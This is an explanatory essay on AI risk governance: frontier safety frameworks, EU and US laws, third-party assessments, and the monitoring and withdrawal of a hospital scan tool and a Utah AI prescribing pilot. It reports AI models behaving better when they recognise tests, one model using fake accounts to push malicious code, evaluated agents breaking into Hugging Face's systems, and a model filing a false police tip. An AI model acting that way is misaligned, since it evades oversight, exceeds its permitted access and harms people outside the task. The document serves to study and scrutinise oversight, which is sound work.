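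Next, the developer tests the model. It may ask the model expert questions, have it attempt parts of the task, or compare how far beginners get with and without its help. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer needs safeguards. For this risk, Anthropic filters questions and answers, exempts trusted users, and rewards people who find ways past the filters. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, because a thief could use them to run the model without any filter. Finally, the developer judges the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model, delay it or restrict its use.

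The provider of the bleed tool follows similar steps, but it can set a maximum share of missed bleeds beforehand and then count the misses. Frontier developers seldom have such a figure. Anthropic's earlier policies listed the controls required at each "AI Safety Level". The company found such lists too rigid for future models, so it now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

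### Three frameworks compared

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned models in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation; misalignment and automated AI research |
| What a threshold triggers | Planned safeguards and a published analysis of the remaining risk | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | A review of the safety case before release; security against theft |
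| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Human control | Monitoring of models used inside the company; evidence about deception and sabotage | Safeguards against misaligned models, including oversight of what they do | Measures for models that could undermine people's ability to direct, change or stop them |

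OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three, but OpenAI confirmed in May 2026 that it remains the basis of the company's approach. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI and Anthropic set very different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. One test for OpenAI's "Critical" level is whether a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the previous pace, if automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. A company whose pace of progress tripled because of AI could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's speed test. OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", which a model reaches when it is as useful to every researcher as a good mid-career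 engineer would be.

All three frameworks address misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In the near term, Anthropic is concerned about models that AI companies use heavily in their own work, because such a model could influence its successors' training or tamper with evidence about their safety. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now treats misalignment and automated AI research as a single area of risk. The two are connected because a model that does much of a laboratory's research has more chances to sabotage it, and people have less time to notice.

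At each company, the people who make decisions under the safety framework also have a business to run. Anthropic has added some internal checks. At least 200 employees receive each risk report without redactions, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with powers over the company's board, can demand an outside review. The board and the trust must both approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that competitors' models pose the danger anyway. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls Google's new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that OpenAI's framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure the company must be that a safeguard works.

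### What the law adds

Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, lawmakers in the EU, California and New York built on them. These laws mostly require developers to have a framework, publish or disclose it, and follow it, but let developers set most of the thresholds.

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties in its safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. Signatories must assess four risks in particular: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which covers people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down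 a model. They must define in advance the levels of risk they will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model when they release it. They must also normally bring in independent evaluators, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

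California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than OpenAI's. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

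New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

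Neither state requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Both laws also base their coverage on how much computing a model uses, so they can miss an equally dangerous model that uses less.

Because these laws can penalise a company for breaking its published promises, they give it a reason to promise less. Both OpenAI and Anthropic keep a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) says its document applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework, which also includes practices the law does not require. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance document contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the document as necessary for flexibility. An assessor should therefore check which of a company's documents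 contains a promise before assuming that a regulator can enforce it.

### Low risk, weak evidence

Anthropic's framework commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months. On misalignment, its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that known misalignment would probably do little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. It adds that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent most of the remaining misalignment from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

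In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

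The rating could therefore go out of date quickly. If models are safe because they are not yet capable of sustained, hidden sabotage, every more capable model weakens the argument. Arguments based on good safeguards or well-understood training could still hold for a new model, but METR found those parts of the case less convincing.

METR described its review as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

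Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. The company discovered it only later and revised an earlier risk rating as a result. An assessor who checked only that the framework required classifiers would have missed the gap.

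### Twice the usual pace

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is based on doubling the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to the work, so that one year brings as much progress as two did then. In the policy's example, the amount of computing and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a company at double the pace would make in one year.

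METR had unusual access to Anthropic between August and October 2026, when its staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

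METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but was very unsure of this figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work could differ.

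A threshold of 2 falls well inside an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so this measurement cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed it. As with the bleed tool's test, the conclusion depends on exactly how the threshold is worded.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought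 the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Including expectations makes an early warning possible, but outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can repeat a test.

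Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans for this stage include much stronger security and logs of all critical development work, with AI searching the logs for threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic must also get an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for AI research. It is unclear whether any current model counts as highly capable, because the company's November statement is based on future models and the company's general pace.

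### Why these tests support weaker expectations

A frontier developer has no sample of catastrophes comparable to the bleed tool's 3,000 test scans. It tests for warning signs instead, and a test can miss them even when the danger is real.

Testers may miss an ability that a model has, because poor instructions, missing tools or too few attempts can all lower its score. If a model fails a dangerous task 100 times in a row, its success rate is below about 3% by the rule of three, but only with those instructions and tools. At a rate of 3%, someone who made 1,000 attempts would expect to succeed 30 times, and better tools might raise that number. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several attempts, although it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated the models was low.

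Tests can also become too easy. If a model solves every task, the developer knows its minimum level of ability but not how far above that level it is. Anthropic wrote in February that ruling out the research threshold was getting harder and required "more subjective" assessments than it would like. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy in this way. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

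A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic lists this as a limitation in its August report and accepts that such awareness may be more common than it believes. The issue figured in a dispute in October, after the UK's AI Security Institute had tested several of Anthropic's models and one of them, Claude Mythos 5, took harmful actions against a real software developer. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the company and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in the tests but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if better training caused it, but might not if the newer models had noticed the test.

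Realistic tests are harder to build for AI models than for radiologists. A hospital can hide planted errors among thousands of real scans, but it is harder to invent a company, with its files, messages and deadlines, that will seem real to a model trained on a large part of the internet. Training can also make test results harder to trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that developers report good results on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

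Finally, the public may not get to see the evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions about the pace of research at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since the concern is about speed, but it leaves readers to trust METR's judgement on a question where METR was very uncertain and much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Assessments can be published without withholding so much of the important evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

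Developers are also trying to monitor what happens inside a model, which could help when its behaviour is misleading. Anthropic already runs monitors that build on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A framework that relied mainly on them would therefore go further than the people who build them recommend.

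### The July 2026 incident

Testing AI systems can itself cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed the incident before a Senate subcommittee in September and stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

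An assessor should therefore ask what protects outsiders during the tests as well as after release. If a framework's safeguards start only when customers get access, they do not cover a period when the developer knows least about the model.

### Who should set the thresholds?

Developers argue that the science is too young for fixed rules. When Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests in 2024, it explained that such tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each in advance. A legislature would be even slower to approve new tests. If a regulator wrote today's best test into law, every model might pass it by next year.

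They also argue that one careful company cannot make the world safe by stopping. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this with narrower promises. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety case, but only while it has a significant lead. It will also delay if its competitors all have strong safety measures and it cannot match them. Otherwise, the company reasons, a pause could let the least careful developers set the pace. OpenAI likewise reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that safety is possible and others follow. He cites Anthropic's strict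 biological safeguards and its support for SB 53 as evidence that the company makes real sacrifices.

Critics reply that a limit is of little use if the company can change it when close to reaching it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026 and reworded the threshold for AI research in two of them. The July change made clear that the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady. The company announced four months later that it had met the threshold anyway, so the change does not prove bad faith, but outsiders could not have stopped a change made for worse reasons.

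If each company may relax its safeguards because a competitor might, all of them can end up with weaker safeguards than any would have chosen. Only a rule that binds every company solves that problem, and Anthropic agrees in principle. In its policy, it says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably to have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Critics doubt how far Anthropic will support this in practice. Mowshowitz describes a leaked bill, drafted by Anthropic for Congress, that would override significant parts of state law. Calvin complained that the bill would also make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

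Amodei has proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators such as METR permanent access similar to an employee's, and has committed Anthropic to doing so. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

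METR's record gives some grounds for confidence. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, apart from free use of the company's models, and it published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. But its reviews are better at identifying problems than at getting them fixed. When METR found the evidence on misalignment far from adequate, nothing in Anthropic's framework required the company to improve that evidence before releasing another model.

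The developers have the better argument about the content of tests. Even Cotra, who wants more outside scrutiny, finds no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and warns that talk of auditing and verifying safety claims may be premature. A regulator that set a pass mark now would be guessing. The critics are more convincing about procedure, which does not depend on the science. Bank supervisors also judge risks that nobody can measure exactly, and banks cannot dismiss them. A law could require a developer to keep the same threshold from the start of a model's testing until the release decision, give reviewers the evidence without redactions, and answer their objections publicly before going ahead.

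## Release, monitoring and withdrawal

After the bleed tool and the radiologists who check it have passed their tests, the provider and the hospital each have to decide whether patients should depend on them. The provider decides when it puts the tool on the market, and the hospital decides when it switches the tool on. Both decide on incomplete evidence, so each should specify which findings would reverse its decision.

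### Who signs, and on what evidence

Under the AI Act, the provider signs a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements and takes responsibility for it by signing. An outside body must assess the bleed tool first, but for most of the listed uses, including hiring, providers may assess their own systems. Buscemi and colleagues note that both routes require verifiable evidence, but an employer that buys recruitment software may be the first outsider to ask for it.

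The hospital can record its own decision on a single page.

| Part of the record | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Signatures | Clinical director and clinical safety officer |
| Evidence on file | The provider's test results, the trial on the hospital's own scans, the planted-error results, a timed test of stopping the tool, and the rota |
| Conditions | Version 3.2, adults only, listed scanners, a radiologist on duty |
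| Expiry | 12 months after signing |
| Suspend at once | An unread scan appears as cleared |
| Investigate within two days | Ten or more missed bleeds in a month |

The safety officer signs too because the director is also responsible for the budget, and the money a tool saves is easier to see than the bleeds it misses. The expiry date means someone has to review the evidence again.

Utah has a similar arrangement for companies that want to test AI in regulated work. Its agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, lasts 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, both the office and the head of the agency that regulates the profession must sign such agreements. A company may propose its own safety benchmarks, but the state must approve them. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* also requires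 a working demo that officials can try to break.

An approval process that requires several signatures can still leave out the people who know the work best. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement late. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board now has a working group that comments on proposals before the state approves them.

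### Utah's three stages

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The software can choose only among approved skin treatments, and it must block or refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the pilot's stages.

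| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

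The state's description matches this one. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) instead describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. Anyone assessing the pilot should check the signed agreement, which the state publishes.

From the second stage on, no physician sees a prescription before it takes effect. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected in May that designs of this kind make human review "episodic rather than continuous". This description is accurate, but the importance of the objection depends on how much harm a mistake can do before the next review. A cream that irritates the skin usually does limited damage in a week, and the patient can stop using it. A missed bleed can kill within hours, so the same review schedule would be indefensible for head scans.

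Responsibility is also a problem, because every prescription goes out under the licence of a physician, the prescriber of record. In the third stage, that physician's name will appear on many prescriptions that no human has read. Utah requires companies to carry insurance or insure themselves, which protects patients' claims for compensation but does less to protect the physician's reputation if the software makes a mistake.

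The state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the acne software is a medical device that needed review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the pilot started. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the earlier refill programme. A company should not treat that signal as approval.

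### When to loosen control

To move to the next stage, Nolla must reach a certain number of patients and meet four other conditions. Physicians must agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions, there must be no serious adverse events, the state must approve in writing, and the software must not have missed any "hard stops", the rules that exclude patients such as pregnant women.

These conditions are sensible, but 100 patients are too few to establish much about any of them. If physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98%. If none of the 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If none of 500 patients had one, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 people in every 10,000.

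The figure for hard stops could be even less certain, because it depends on how many excluded patients try to enrol. If only five try and the software blocks them all, it could still be letting through up to 45% of such patients. The state could learn more by having testers pose as pregnant or under-age patients, much as a hospital plants errors among its scans. Utah does have outside auditors stress-test the safeguards.

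Nolla also cites evidence beyond the first 100 patients. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, its medical adviser says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The company also says clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. But agreement is only indirect evidence that a treatment is right, especially if the physicians see the AI's choice first. Physicians should write down their own prescription before they see the AI's.

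Acne creams often take two or three months to work, so a four-week first stage could end before anyone knows whether the patients got better. Utah should therefore require results from a minimum number of patients after a full course of treatment, rather than only counting those who have started.

Doctronic's AI could originally move to the second phase, where it has more freedom, after 250 refills in total. It might have reached that total with one group of drugs and then used the added freedom on another group it had hardly handled. The state found the single count too crude and now requires 250 refills within each group of drugs before that group can advance.

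A hospital could likewise loosen control of the bleed tool separately for each scanner and patient group. Scans from patients with recent skull surgery might stay in the first stage for years because such scans are rare.

The third stage must also be able to detect a decline. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten were wrong, a random 10% sample would miss all ten in about one month in three. Physicians also review every reported side effect, but a patient who gets a useless cream may stop using it and never complain.

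The strongest part of the Utah scheme is its response to failures. A company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription, without anyone having to show that a single event is statistically significant. This works because the scheme can return to its first stage, which requires the company to keep enough physicians to review every prescription.

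### What the EU requires after release

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, Article 72 will require providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Much of that data has to come from deployers, who must monitor the system and pass on relevant information. If a hospital never tells the provider about bleeds that the system missed, the provider's figures will overstate the system's performance.

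Article 73 of the AI Act covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must generally report an incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Health incidents involving medical devices are still reported under medical device law. The bleed tool's provider would therefore report under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights law, such as unlawful discrimination against patients from one ethnic group.

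The hospital must suspend the tool and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed presents a risk. EU product law defines such a risk as a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the intended use. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so the hospital should choose one before release. Otherwise, its managers may spend weeks debating whether eight missed bleeds in a month are too many.

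Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log that only lists actions cannot establish whether a human could have intervened. For that, the log must also record who had the authority to act and how much time they had. Suppose the tool clears a scan at 02:10 and the patient leaves at 02:25. The hospital can judge the radiologist fairly only if it knows whether anyone on duty could have changed the result in those 15 minutes. Janssen proposes testing the argument with expert panels but reports no results yet. The hospital can check it with little effort by trying to reconstruct one old case.

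### Approving updates in advance

Suppose the provider wants to retrain the tool on small bleeds close to bone, which it often misses. The provider might leave the flaw in place if every update needed a full new review. But if updates never needed one, the tool patients depend on could soon differ from the version that passed the tests.

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer includes a predetermined change control plan in its application. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan for an AI device describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a new version follows the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without another application.

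For the bleed tool, the plan could allow retraining on new scans, provided the new version meets the same pass marks as before and finds at least as many large bleeds as the old one. A version that failed would not be released. The plan has to keep the device within its intended use, so the manufacturer could not use the plan to turn the tool into a brain tumour detector.

Similarly, under the AI Act, a change that the provider planned and documented at the first conformity assessment does not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment.

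Under either system, regulators approve the method before anyone knows the result, so the hospital should treat each update as a small release. It can run the new version in the background for a few weeks and review the scans on which the two versions disagree. It also has to tell the radiologists what changed. If they have learned to look for missed bleeds near bone and the new version misses bleeds elsewhere, their checks may catch fewer of its errors even if the tool has improved.

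### An alarm for missed bleeds

With about 83 bleeds a month and a miss rate of 5%, the hospital should expect about four missed bleeds, but chance alone will sometimes produce seven or eight. The chance of ten or more is

1 − Σ C(83, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(83 − k), summed over k from 0 to 9, ≈ 0.8%,

where C(83, k) is the number of ways to choose k bleeds from 83. An alarm at ten would therefore sound falsely in about 1% of months, or roughly once in ten years. If the miss rate doubled to 10%, however, the same alarm would sound in only about one month in three.

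On average, the alarm would take about three months to go off, and the tool would miss about 13 more bleeds in that time than it should. There is about a 10% chance that the alarm would still not have gone off after six months. The hospital can change the threshold or collect more cases.

| Alarm | False alarms at a 5% miss rate | Alarms if the miss rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more misses in a month | About 1% of months | 32% of months |
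| 8 or more misses in a month | 6% of months | 60% of months |
| 22 or more misses in a quarter | About 1% of quarters | 77% of quarters |
| 67 or more misses in a month at 12 such hospitals together | About 1% of months | Nearly every month, if the rate doubles at all 12 |

Lowering the threshold to eight catches the problem sooner but causes a false alarm about every year and a half. That is probably worthwhile if an alarm only means that a radiologist spends an afternoon looking for a common cause, but it would not be if every alarm shut down the tool.

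Pooling data from 12 hospitals works best for detecting a software fault, which affects all of them, and works badly for a local fault. If the miss rate doubled at only one hospital, the pooled alarm would sound in about one month in 20. The provider should therefore monitor the total while each hospital monitors its own scans.

### Misses that nobody counts

All these figures assume that the hospital learns of every missed bleed, but it will not. If radiologists reread the cleared scans and find 60% of the misses, the hospital will know of two or three a month instead of four. An alarm set at ten would then be almost useless. Lowering the threshold to seven would keep false alarms to about 1% of months, but the alarm would sound in only 23% of months if the miss rate doubled.

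Worse, careless checking makes the tool look better. If the tool's miss rate doubled while the radiologists' catch rate fell from 60% to 30%, the number of known misses would stay the same. The hospital can therefore interpret the count only if it keeps measuring the catch rate with planted errors.

Without rereading, the hospital learns of misses only when patients return. Those who die at home or go to another hospital may never appear in the figures. The hospital can ask neighbouring hospitals and the coroner to report such cases, but that may take weeks.

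Some faults are easier to detect. Buscemi and colleagues include drift detection among their tests, in which an assessor checks that someone monitors changes in the incoming data and how the system behaves when they occur. The hospital could track image quality and the share of scans flagged on each scanner. It could also run the same 100 old scans through the tool every night. The answers should stay the same unless the software changes, so a faulty update would show up by morning. This check would not reveal a new problem with the patients or the scanners, because it uses only old scans.

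Counting flags is not enough to detect a rise in missed bleeds. If the miss rate doubled, the tool would correctly flag about 75 bleeds a month instead of 79, and the number of patients with bleeds varies by more than that from month to month.

### Eighty-one days in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It filled in a form indicating that it might have information about the case. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

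The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the police said that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

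Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems right, but the spam label prevented harm in Philadelphia, and Anthropic could not have relied on it. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone told them where the tip came from.

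A reporting deadline alone would not have solved this. The AI Act's deadlines for serious incidents start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that rarely checks its logs can take months and still report on time. The requirements should therefore also limit detection time. For an agent that uses real websites, they could make the developer search the logs every day for submitted forms, payments and messages, and tell the recipients of any sent in error within two days. An assessor could test this by having a practice agent submit a harmless false form and recording how long the developer takes to notice.

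The same 81-day delay would be disastrous at the hospital. Suppose a faulty update made the bleed tool miss half of all bleeds. It would miss about 111 in that time, compared with 11 in normal use. If the nightly check on old scans exposed the fault the next morning, the tool would have missed only one or two bleeds.

The hospital can write different detection times into its release decision for different faults. A day is realistic for a broken update. If the miss rate doubles, the hospital might not detect it even within six months using only its own data and a monthly alarm set at ten. If the hospital considers that too long, it has to reread more scans, pool data with other hospitals or do without the tool.

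### Taking the tool out of use

The quickest way to withdraw a faulty update is to go back to the previous version. The provider has to keep that version ready to run, and the hospital should practise the switch. A rollback works only if the update caused the problem. If the tool misreads images because the hospital has replaced a scanner, the previous version will probably misread them too. Buscemi and colleagues also want redundant components that keep a system working when one part fails, but a spare copy of the same software would make the same mistakes.

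Once the hospital stops using the tool, it needs people who can do the work. If it had let the tool clear scans without a radiologist reading them, stopping would add about 22 scans a day, or 67 minutes of reading, to the radiologists' work. A hospital that used the tool to cut its staff may no longer have enough people to work without it.

The hospital should regularly practise its plan for working without the tool. It could switch off the tool's worklist for one shift every few months, on a day with an extra radiologist on duty. It would measure how long urgent scans wait and check whether anyone still expects the tool to flag them. If urgent patients wait too long, the hospital should fix the rota before it has to rely on the plan.

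Withdrawing a tool can also cause harm. If radiologists working alone would miss more bleeds than the faulty tool, it may be safer to keep the tool's flags, hide its "clear" results and have radiologists read every scan until the provider has a fix. This works only if the flags are still reliable. When the tool returns to full use, a radiologist should again check every result at first.

After switching off the tool, the hospital still has to use its log to trace the patients the tool has already cleared. If the hospital found the fault after ten days, it would have about 220 scans to reread, which would take 11 hours. After 81 days, it would have about 1,800, which would take 90 hours, and it would be too late to help many of the patients.

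The hospital should reread the most recent scans first and call back anyone whose scan shows a bleed. If it cannot reread them all within a day or two, it should also warn the other patients and their doctors about the symptoms to watch for, even though most of these patients will be healthy. The hospital has to inform the provider, because other hospitals may be using the same version. The provider must then warn those hospitals, whose patients could be going home with the same wrong result.
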